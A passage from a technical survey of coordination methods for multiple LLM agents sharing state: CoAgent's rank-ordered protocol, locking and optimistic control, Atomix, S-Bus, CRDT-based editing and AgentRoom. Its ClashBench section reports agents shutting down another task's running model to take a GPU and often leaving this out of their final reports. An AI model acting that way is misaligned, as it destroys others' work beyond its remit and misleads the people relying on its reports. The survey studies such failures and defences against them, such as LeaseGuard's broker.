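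Lyu and colleagues write that a stronger model would not have acted differently. This may be an overstatement, because A's closing check listed the new canary and A judged it to be outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. But the closing check would have missed the canary if B had created it slightly later from the image B had already read.

### The same case under five methods

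Lyu and colleagues ran this case under five methods. CoAgent's protocol is called MTPO, for Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order.

| Method | Time | Final image on the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, one agent after the other | 50.2 s | good |
| Uncoordinated | 31.8 s | bad |
| 2PL | 53.1 s | good |
| OCC | 63.7 s | good |
| CoAgent's protocol | 32.8 s | good |

The clock in these runs apparently starts earlier than in the timeline above, so A's repair of geo comes at about 16 seconds.

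Under 2PL, both agents began by reading widely and kept shared locks on what they had read. A's lock on the list of deployments also covered any deployment that might join the list, so B could not create the canary. B's lock on geo kept A from repairing it. At about 16 seconds each agent was waiting for the other, and the system aborted B. A then made its repairs. B restarted with an empty context, but its first read had to wait for a lock that A held until A finished. In total B waited about 21 seconds and redid its whole task, so the run took slightly longer than serial work.

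Under OCC, neither agent waited. B had surveyed the whole cluster at the start, so its read set included all three deployments that A repaired. A committed first, and B then failed validation. The failure didn't show which part of B's work was wrong. B discarded about 32 seconds of work and started again, although only one of the three repairs affected the canary.

Under CoAgent's protocol, the agents worked as freely as in the uncoordinated run. When A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds, the software notified B of the object's name and new value. At its next step, B reread geo, concluded that only the canary's image depended on the old value, and corrected the image with one command. The canary's label and routing entry stayed in place. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair, while the full retry under OCC took about 29 seconds. The run used 20% more tokens than serial work.

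### An order fixed at launch

CoAgent gives each agent a rank before it starts. The final state must match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in that order. In the replay, A came before B, so A never had to learn about the canary, but B had to end up with the image that A left. If the ranks had been reversed, B would have been right to copy the bad image, and the notice would have gone to A, which would have added the canary to its repairs.

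A system that told every agent about every relevant change could run forever. Suppose x and y are both 16. A must set x to half of y, and B must set y to half of x. Both read 16 and write 8. Each then learns that the other number has changed and writes 4, then 2, and so on. If A ranks first, it sets x to 8 and receives no notice about y. B learns that x is now 8, sets y to 4 and stops. The result is the same as running A and then B.

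The rank also determines what an agent may see. If M(o, r) is the result of applying, in rank order, all writes to object o by agents ranked r or earlier, then a read of o by agent j returns

M(o, rank of j)

So if A had listed the deployments after B created the canary, the software would have left the canary out. It has three ways to produce such a view of the past:

1. For files and other data that are cheap to copy, it keeps a copy after every write and runs the read on the right one.
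2. For things it can't copy, such as a list of running programs, it stores the output of the read command after every write.
3. For the rest, such as an arbitrary database query, it undoes the later-ranked writes on the live system and then runs the read.

Writes take effect immediately, so they can arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a service runs 10 copies. Agent A, ranked first, has to add 2 copies, and agent B has to double the number. If B acts first, the number rises to 20. When A's write arrives, the software undoes the doubling and adds 2 to get 12, and repeating the doubling gives 24. In one passage of the paper, the software repeats the undone write itself, and in another it notifies B, which decides whether to repeat the write. If B had set the number to 20 regardless of the old value, the software would only record A's late addition, because it could not affect the final number.

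Notices travel only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, so two agents can't keep overturning each other's work. The receiving agent may keep, change or withdraw its work, and a notice can reopen a task that the agent considered finished. An agent receives a notice at its next model call, so if it is in the middle of a long answer, it finishes that answer using old information. Yang and colleagues suggest that future protocols could interrupt generation instead.

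### Undo steps and irreversible actions

It is often impossible to work out how to undo a write after it has happened. For example, deleting a database also deletes the information needed to restore it. CoAgent therefore requires every tool that changes something to have three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, which for a database deletion is a copy of the tables and their contents. The second makes the change. The third restores the earlier state, and the software can run it at any time until the agent commits.

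Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent refuses these until every earlier-ranked agent has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. The last agent in the order may therefore have to wait for all the others.

The guarantee covers the final state of the objects that CoAgent tracks, but not the effects a write has before it is undone. If an agent switches a live service to a faulty image for ten seconds, users may see errors during that time.

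CoAgent also requires that each command's reads and writes be known, so agents cannot use an unrestricted command line. A separate agent, the ToolSmith, builds tools for the working agents. It can read anything in the cluster but change nothing. In a test on 71 AIOpsLab tasks, it started with no tools and built 25, including 12 that make changes, each with a working undo step. An agent using these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line, at 86% of the cost. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tool list, which pointed the agent towards likely faults. The tasks did not compete with one another, so the test measured only the tools, not the protocol.

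### The correctness argument and its weak point

The proof sketch relies on three assumptions:

1. Each agent would succeed if it worked alone from a suitable starting state.
2. Agents act on shared state only through registered tools, stay within the reads and writes that each tool declares, and deal with every notice before their next action.
3. An agent that receives a notice correctly judges whether the change matters, and redoes exactly the work that depended on the old value.

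Once all agents have finished and no notice is outstanding, the software has put the writes to every object into rank order. By the third assumption, an agent that received a late value has behaved as if it had read that value in the first place. The actual run is therefore equivalent to one in which every read and write happens at its agent's place in the order. In that run, every conflict arrow points from an earlier agent to a later one, so the arrows can't form a cycle and the actual run is serializable.

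Software can enforce most of the second assumption. The third depends on the model's judgement, and no proof can guarantee it. An agent that wrongly dismisses a notice leaves the same kind of silent error that the protocol is meant to prevent. With 2PL or OCC, serializability doesn't depend on whether the model understands the conflict.

### Results on ten workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. Because the original tasks never compete for the same object, they wrote a second task for each one that would collide with it, and a test for whether the final state matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order. They ran each pair ten times under each method with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

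| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | about 1.5× | about the same | only 13% of runs were correct |
| 2PL | 1.04× | substantially more | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| OCC | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per run |
| CoAgent's protocol | 1.4× | 1.15× | a misjudged notice in 5% of runs |

Both classical methods produced far more correct runs than no coordination, but only CoAgent also kept most of the speed of parallel work. Its correctness was about 5% lower than with serial work.

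The agent pairs in these tests were designed to collide, so the figures don't show how often agents collide in practice or how each method performs when collisions are rare. The comparison is fair in that all five methods ran on CoAgent's software with the same tools and logging. But the researchers also chose how 2PL and OCC would work, and under both, an aborted agent started over without its context. A version of OCC that let the agent keep its context, as STORM does, might come much closer to CoAgent, but the paper doesn't test one.

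Khan found less overhead from the classical methods. In 1,800 sessions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a serializable form of snapshot isolation increased token use by about 8% on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. Locking multiplied token use by at most 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude. One likely reason is that a conflict in Khan's tests wastes a single generation, whereas Lyu and colleagues restarted entire tasks. Breaking long tasks into short transactions may therefore avoid much of the overhead, but it gives up protection against conflicts that span several steps, as in the canary case.

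The 5% figure for misjudged notices means that in 5 of 100 runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged how it affected the task. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Each run had only two agents, and larger teams would produce more notices. If agents had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice, they would judge all the notices correctly in only 36% of projects with 20 important notices. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such mistakes, but they didn't test this.

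### Checks that reject harmless changes

A check on the write avoids relying on the model's judgement, but it can reject work that is still valid. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with an agent waiting for approval to refund £80 under a limit of £100. Meanwhile, the customer's name changes, or the limit falls to £90. Either change raises a version number, but the refund is still allowed. If the limit falls to £50, or another worker pays the refund first, the agent must stop. The team's software, ATR, stores the conditions that justify an action and rechecks those that a change affects. In a test without language models, a plain version check sent all 84,000 cases with harmless changes back for replanning, and ATR sent none. Those cases repeat a handful of scenarios, and developers had written every condition by hand.

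Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, made a more detailed comparison in a PostgreSQL database. They used sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job or granting a role, and changed the data just before each write. Some of the changes made the operation unsafe and others did not. They compared three checks:

| What the check requires | Harmless changes after which it blocked the write | Unsafe writes under the declared conditions |
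|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0 |
| The row the agent read has the same version | 80% | 0 |
| The conditions for the operation still hold | 0% | 0 |

The figure is 80% because the test was designed so that four fifths of the harmless changes touched the row in question. The ranking of the three checks matters more than the exact rates. In a busier test, where 70% of the competing writes were harmless, agents safely completed 78% of their attempts with the third check, 34% with the second and 4% with the first.

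The third check catches only the dangers covered by its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five dangers that the list did not mention, such as an expired approval, and it let all five through. The version check stopped three of them. It missed the other two because they changed a different table, so the row's version stayed the same.

Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. In one case, an agent deleted a file record while another process was adding a reference to it. The researchers added a condition to delete the record only if it had no references. When the two operations overlapped, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials, because the database had checked for references before the new one was committed. The condition worked once both processes had to lock the same row before starting. A rule for the canary would face a similar problem, since it would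 have to cover everyone who changes geo as well as everyone who creates canaries.

A version check can also fail if the agent supplies the version number. No unsafe writes got through when software recorded the version at the time of the read, but 4.9% of all decisions led to one when the models wrote the number into their own requests. In 44% of its requests, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. This supports agent-coherence's design, which doesn't let agents handle version numbers.

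Zheng and colleagues also tested how the wording of a rejection affects what an agent does next. In every case, trying again would have been unsafe.

| What the agent learned | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
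| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

CoAgent's notices resemble the second row, because they name the object and give its new value. The software can't identify which condition failed, because only the agent has access to its reason for reading the object. The percentages may not apply to CoAgent, because they come from small open models responding to a rejection. Still, they suggest that missing information in the notices, and not only the model, causes some of the misjudgments.

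### Atomix: transactions around tool calls

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's tool calls into transactions. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, the other bookings must be cancelled and the email must not go out.

Atomix handles each kind of action differently. It makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them later. It holds back the email and tells the agent only that the message is in a queue. When the agent has finished, Atomix seals the transaction, which means that it accepts no further reads or actions for it. The transaction can commit once no earlier work on the same resources is still outstanding:

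commit T only if progress(r) ≥ time(T), for every resource r that T has read or changed

Here time(T) is transaction T's place in a common order, and progress(r) is the point in that order up to which all work on r has finished. If an earlier transaction changes something that T has read, Atomix aborts T and runs it again, whereas CoAgent asks the agent to repair only the affected part.

Whether Atomix would prevent the canary fault depends on where developers draw transaction boundaries. If each agent's whole task were one transaction, and the record of its reads included the list of deployments, Atomix should detect the conflict and make one agent start again. If A's search and repairs were separate transactions, the search would already have committed when B created the canary, and nothing would connect the search to the later repairs. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend transactions larger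 than a single call but smaller than a long workflow. Lyu and colleagues object that an agent's context still contains what it read in one transaction when it begins the next.

In 500 test cases, a workflow failed or became invalid before its email should have gone out. Atomix, which holds back irreversible actions, sent none of these emails. A system that relied on later compensation sent 400, because emails cannot be recalled. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300. CoAgent also depends on correct labels.

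Atomix also prevented conflicting changes when several agents worked on the same customer order. With GPT-4o-mini, each unprotected run had three violations with four agents and seven with eight. OCC prevented these by rejecting three and seven writes per run, so only one agent's write succeeded at the first attempt. Atomix reports no rejected commits and no waiting, but it may still have repeated work, because it reruns a transaction whose reads are outdated before trying to commit it. In a combined test with faults, conflicts and emails, 84% of Atomix runs ended cleanly at the lower fault rate, compared with 82% for OCC and 81% for a lock on the whole workflow, but these differences could be due to chance.

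### Protecting another task's running processes

Serializability doesn't stop one agent from destroying another's work on purpose. If A starts a service and B then deletes it to free memory, the result matches a valid serial order. CoAgent and Atomix would both allow it.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when another task already holds a resource they need. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job and found that a model serving requests was using the GPU. It shut that model down and reported only that training was running. Across 268 cases and 17 models, agents completed their own task and broke the other one in 44.5% of runs. Adding a sentence that asked them not to affect existing work reduced this rate only to 38.2%. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. In 31.9% of the deliberate takeovers that the researchers audited,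 the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. Every case forced a conflict, so these rates don't show how often such damage happens in ordinary use.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeaseGuard*, address this with a lease on each resource that a running task depends on, such as a process, port, file or share of memory. The lease records the owner and a way to test whether the owner is still healthy. Before an agent's action runs, a program called a broker looks up the resource and decides what to allow:

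- Harmless actions go ahead.
- An action that would take too much capacity runs with a limit.
- An action that would break a healthy task needs a one-time permission for that exact resource. Without it, the agent must wait or choose an alternative, such as a different port.

In 60 artificial conflicts with two small models, unauthorised takeovers occurred in 73.3% of runs even when the models were instructed to preserve other tasks. LeaseGuard reduced this to zero, and both tasks survived and succeeded in 91.7% of runs, up from 21.7%. An ordinary lock around the broker's decisions had no effect because it controlled only the order in which the broker approved harmful actions. The models chose from a fixed list of actions and could not bypass the broker, but an agent with administrator access to a real cluster might.

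In LeaseGuard, an expired lease endangers the slow worker itself by removing its protection, unlike an expired lease that guards a write. When the researchers tested a healthy task that had missed a renewal, the broker let another agent destroy it. They conclude that the broker needs either dependable renewal or evidence that the task has stopped.

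## Keeping every agent's write in a shared document: S-Bus, CodeCRDT and AgentRoom

Agents also share plans, specifications and notes. Software can keep one agent's text from erasing another's by making agents with outdated information redo their work, or by merging simultaneous edits automatically. Researchers have tested both approaches, and with either one the resulting text can contradict itself.

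### How S-Bus works out what an agent has read

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that stores shared documents and checks each write against what the writer has read. Agents fetch and save documents through ordinary web requests. Every document has a version number.

In Khan's example, four agents work on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Each writes its own document, such as a migration script or test data, and all read a shared description of the database, `db_schema`.

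| Step | Event | `db_schema` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The migration agent and the test agent fetch the description | version 3, PostgreSQL |
| 2 | Another agent switches the project to SQLite for testing | version 4, SQLite |
| 3 | The migration agent tries to save a script for PostgreSQL | version 4, SQLite |

Without a check, the server accepts the migration script at step 3. No text is lost, because only one agent writes the script, but the script is for the wrong database. The test agent makes the same mistake. A version check on the script itself would pass.

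S-Bus prevents this with a log for each agent:

1. When an agent fetches a document, the server records the document's name and version in that agent's log.
2. When the agent saves its own document, the server blocks all other writes and compares every other document in the log with its current version.
3. If one of them has changed, the server rejects the save.
4. Otherwise it checks that the agent's own document still has the version the agent expected, stores the new text and raises the version number.

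In the example, the migration agent's log contains version 3 of `db_schema`, but the current version is 4. The server therefore rejects the script, and the agent fetches the description again and rewrites the script for SQLite.

This is optimistic concurrency control, with much the same rule as STORM's check on file versions. The server reconstructs each read set from the requests, so agents don't have to declare what they have read, but they must supply the expected version of the document they are saving. Khan assumes that agents report this version honestly, although Zheng and colleagues found that models sometimes miscopy version numbers.

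The database switch is only an illustration. When Khan had four agents work on this Django bug, they tried to save 60 times, and the server rejected none of the attempts.

### What the check prevented

In a harder test of the check, Khan had four GPT-4o-mini agents design a data pipeline. Each agent wrote the plan for one component and read all four plans. The 80 runs covered eight settings, such as healthcare and online games. None of the 638 saves accepted with the check were based on an outdated version of another agent's plan, compared with 590 of 639 (92.3%) without it.

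The zero mainly confirms that the software works, because the server rejects exactly the saves that this measure counts. The 92.3% applies to agents that keep rewriting documents they all depend on. The rate was between 90% and 94% in every setting, which Khan attributes to the design of the test. The check's drawback is that the server rejected roughly 15 saves per run, while accepting about 16.

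Khan didn't measure whether the outdated saves made the pipeline designs worse. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, four agents again wrote separate documents, and a language model rated every run coherent, with or without the check. Khan concludes that the check neither helps nor harms quality in this arrangement. However, because every run got the top mark, the experiment can't reveal a difference, and nobody has compared this judge's ratings with those of human experts.

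Ordinary databases can provide the same protection. Khan built versions of the server on PostgreSQL and Redis, and neither accepted an outdated save in stress tests with hundreds of thousands of conflicts. S-Bus was faster in the first comparison, but this advantage disappeared with 16 or more agents once all three versions used the same programming language. Khan therefore presents S-Bus's main benefit as convenience for agent developers.

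### Hidden reads

The check covers only documents in the log. It misses *hidden reads*, in which an agent uses a document from its conversation history without sending the server a request.

To estimate how common hidden reads are, Khan recorded 8,400 steps by GPT-4o-mini agents and searched their output for document names. Only 26.1% of the references in a single step were visible to the server as requests. The hidden share ranged from 51% to 84% across ten kinds of programming task. The measure is rough because an agent may name a document it doesn't use or use one without naming it.

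Keeping the log for a whole session closes much of the gap. Suppose the migration agent fetches `db_schema` at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, without sending another request. The log still contains the version from step 5, so the server can reject the save if the description has changed since. In another test, session logs contained 99.8% of the documents that agents reported using. But when a human annotator checked a sample of such reports, about half of the claimed uses were not genuine. Khan estimates that the logs cover less than 70% of the reads that actually influenced the work.

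A long log also causes unnecessary rejections, because it still lists documents the agent opened once and no longer needs, and a change to any of them blocks the agent's next save.

S-Bus doesn't log other reads, such as when the migration agent gets the database description from a colleague's message or from another server. It also doesn't track searches, so it would miss a conflict like the one over the Kubernetes canary.

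Even a complete log would show only what the server delivered, and an agent may ignore what it receives. Suppose the migration agent writes its script from version 3, fetches version 4, and then saves the old script unchanged. The server accepts the script because the agent's latest request was for the current version. Khan tested a tool with this weakness, which fetched the latest version of a document when an agent mentioned it but didn't make the model rewrite its text. All 20 trials ended with corrupted content, the same result as with no check.

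Any check that compares versions has this limit, including STORM's, and CoAgent's notices likewise depend on how the agent responds.

### When every contribution survives

The results differed when all four agents wrote to the same document. Khan tested this with an investment portfolio, a patient record and the design of a programming interface, in 90 runs with the check and 90 without.

| | With the check | Without the check |
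|---|---|---|
| Successful writes | 53.4% | 25.0% |
| Contradictory documents | 90 of 90 (100%) | 77 of 90 (85.6%) |
| Consistent documents | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 (4.4%) |

Without the check, the last of four simultaneous writes replaced the other three, which lost three quarters of the work but also removed some contradictions. With the check, agents retried rejected writes until their contributions were accepted. A portfolio plan could then give the share of equities as 65% in one place and 60% in another.

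The difference of 14.4 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but neither arrangement produced usable documents. The same kind of unvalidated judge rated the results. Khan recommends that agents take turns on a single document, but this experiment didn't test that.

Having the agents take turns might not be enough. If each agent adds its own figure without removing the old one, the document still ends up with the same contradiction. At least one agent has to read the whole document and decide which figure is right.

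More up-to-date information didn't solve the problem either. In another test where four agents wrote one document, the judge rated 40.6% of the results corrupted when all four had current information, and 29.1% when one worked from an old copy. Khan's explanation is that agents with the same information proposed overlapping patches for the same step, while the agent with the old copy worked on something else.

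Retries also take longer as more agents compete for one document. If a share r of attempts fails, independently each time, the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

1 − r^K

With 16 agents, 85.6% of attempts failed. At that rate, an agent would have about a 54% chance of saving its work within S-Bus's default limit of five attempts, and would need about 20 attempts for a 95% chance.

A language model could instead merge the conflicting texts. Khan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on 45 pairs of conflicting edits. When the model merged the same pair twice, the two results differed substantially in two thirds of the cases. Merging also took a median of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for rejecting one edit and having the agent try again.

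### Documents that merge automatically

A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) merges edits by fixed rules instead. Each participant has a copy of the data and can change it at any time without a lock. The copies exchange their changes and must *converge*. Weidner and Kleppmann (2023), in *The Art of the Fugue*, define convergence as any two copies being identical once they have processed the same changes, even if the changes arrived in a different order.

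For text, a CRDT gives every character a permanent identifier that determines its place. To insert a character between two others with identifiers a and b, the software creates a new identifier c such that

a < c < b

Deleting a character only marks it as deleted, because another participant may be inserting text next to it. Each copy sorts the characters by identifier and hides the deleted ones, so all copies show the same text.

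That text may still be nonsense. In an example from Weidner and Kleppmann, a shopping list contains the word "milk". One user adds "eggs" below it while another adds "bread". With invented identifiers between 0 and 1, the merge could look like this:

| Identifier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | e | | | g | | g | | s | |
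| Second user | | b | r | | e | | a | | d |
| Merged text | e | b | r | g | e | g | a | s | d |

Both copies converge on "ebrgegasd", which has no missing letters but isn't a word either user wrote. Kleppmann, Gomes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interleaving anomalies in collaborative text editors* that convergence alone doesn't make an editor usable.

Newer algorithms such as Fugue keep each user's passage together, but they don't check whether two passages are compatible. Suppose a web shop's configuration file sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100. One agent replaces the 100 with 50 while another replaces it with 80. The CRDT deletes the 100 and keeps both new numbers, so the minimum becomes 5080 or 8050. A version check would have rejected the second edit, and the agent that made it could have chosen between 50 and 80.

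Developers can avoid this by storing the threshold as a single value instead of text. Many CRDTs then apply a last-writer-wins rule, which makes all copies agree on one value but discards the other agent's update without notice.

CRDTs suit data to which agents only add. A CRDT list would have kept the simultaneous additions that Letta's shared memory lost. But Khan argues that no merge can preserve two incompatible statements, such as choices of different databases. Likewise, the CRDT that the research group Ink & Switch developed for formatted text guarantees convergence, but the group aims to preserve users' intentions only "as much as possible".

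### CodeCRDT: faster on some tasks, slower on others

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) applied this method to agents writing code in one shared document. An outlining agent first wrote a skeleton with placeholders. Up to five other agents then claimed placeholders and filled them in while watching each other's edits. Another agent evaluated the finished code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pugachev ran each of six small web application tasks 50 times with the agents working in sequence and 50 times with them working in parallel.

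| Task | In sequence | In parallel | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 s | 35.9 s | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 s | 64.3 s | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | 56.1 s | 52.2 s | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 s | 83.2 s | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 s | 76.5 s | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualizer | 66.4 s | 92.6 s | +39.4% | +189% |

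Parallel runs took 13.1% longer overall, and were slower on exactly the three tasks where the agents wrote much more code. Parallel agents needed less time per character on five of the six tasks, so Pugachev attributes the slowdown to the extra code rather than coordination. But users want a working program, and if agents write twice as much code because they work separately, then working in parallel still causes the slowdown. Pugachev thinks the extra code is largely optimisations and safety checks. Some of it could be duplicated work, which the study didn't measure.

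All copies of the document converged in every run. Pugachev checked 60 of the 600 runs by hand for semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types, and reports a rate of about 5% to 10%, which is only three to six runs. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which don't fit the overall rate if all these figures measure the same thing.

The programs contained type errors even though the rate of semantic conflicts was low. Multiplying the paper's error rates by the average code length gives roughly 7 to 70 type errors per program for parallel runs and 60 to 115 for sequential ones. Convergence therefore didn't ensure correct code, though parallel runs had fewer type errors than sequential ones on most tasks.

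The agents claimed placeholders through a last-writer-wins field. Each agent wrote its name there, waited 50 milliseconds and read the field again. If its name was still there, it started work. Pugachev's proof that only one agent can win assumes all copies agree by the end of the wait. But the paper reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200 milliseconds, so two agents could each still see their own name and do the same work.

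A claim also expired after 120 seconds, like a lease, but the paper describes no fencing token to stop a slow agent from writing after its replacement has started.

### AgentRoom: announcing who holds which file

Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, combined a CRDT with explicit announcements between two agents working on shared files. The CRDT merges simultaneous edits, and the agents have tools for claiming a file, sending messages and seeing what their partner is doing. The claiming tool rejects a claim on a file that the partner holds, but claims are advisory, so agents can still edit files they haven't claimed.

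Cho and Lee argue that a CRDT can't replace such claims because it doesn't stop agents from choosing the same file. If N agents each pick one of K files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same one is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

With five files, this gives 20% for two agents and 81% for four.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents had ten minutes to build the server for a financial ledger. The pairs all used about the same amount of computing, roughly twice as much as the single agent. A language model scored the code from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later started each server and tested ten functions, such as creating an account.

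| Arrangement | Mean score | Functions that worked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with separate files, combined at the end | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| Single agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents with shared files and a CRDT | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| The same, with instructions and the claim and message tools | 0.669 | 5.06 |

Cho and Lee credit the gain to explicit coordination, in which agents claim files and announce their progress, rather than to the CRDT. Their main evidence is the gap of 0.213 between the full system and separate files (p = 0.003). But the two arrangements also differ in how they combine the agents' work. With separate files, the later copy of a file replaced any earlier copy with the same name, so one agent's `server.ts` could silently overwrite the other's. Every combined program started, but none of its other functions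 worked. Merging the separate files through Git, as CAID does, would have been a stronger comparison.

Moving from separate to shared files accounts for 0.119 of the gap, more than half. The tools added 0.081, about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. Shared files alone did almost as well as the full system in the test of working functions, and also in the language model's scores for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.657 versus 0.662). The experiment shows that two agents did better when they could see each other's files, but it is only weak evidence that announcements helped. It also can't show what the CRDT contributed, because no pair shared ordinary files without one.

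Across four tasks and three models, single agents gave up early in 31% of runs, typically leaving one unfinished file, while pairs did so in 5%. This result doesn't depend on the language model's scores. A pair has an advantage even without coordination, because if each agent gave up independently 31% of the time, both would do so in about 10% of runs.

Enforcing claims strictly might have made the results worse. In 65 runs with usable records, an average of 11% of the changed files had no claim. Runs with at least one such file scored 0.67 on average, compared with 0.58 for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it may be because agents could make useful fixes in each other's files. In one run, an agent fixed a one-line error in another agent's file that was blocking all the tests. The average score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

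### Recording a disagreement

Shared memory can also record that agents disagree. In an example from *LatticeMind* (2026), agent A reads the official policy and writes that approvals follow a new procedure, while agent B relies on an outdated note and writes that the old procedure still applies. A CRDT list would keep both statements side by side. LatticeMind gives each statement a status, so a later reader can easily find the trusted one and still see that another agent disagreed.

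The software then needs a way to decide which statement to trust. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a language model to process each write. The software adds the source and an authority score itself, so an agent can't make its own claim look more reliable. These rules work for the approval procedure if the official policy is up to date, but they may favour the wrong statement if the policy is the outdated document.
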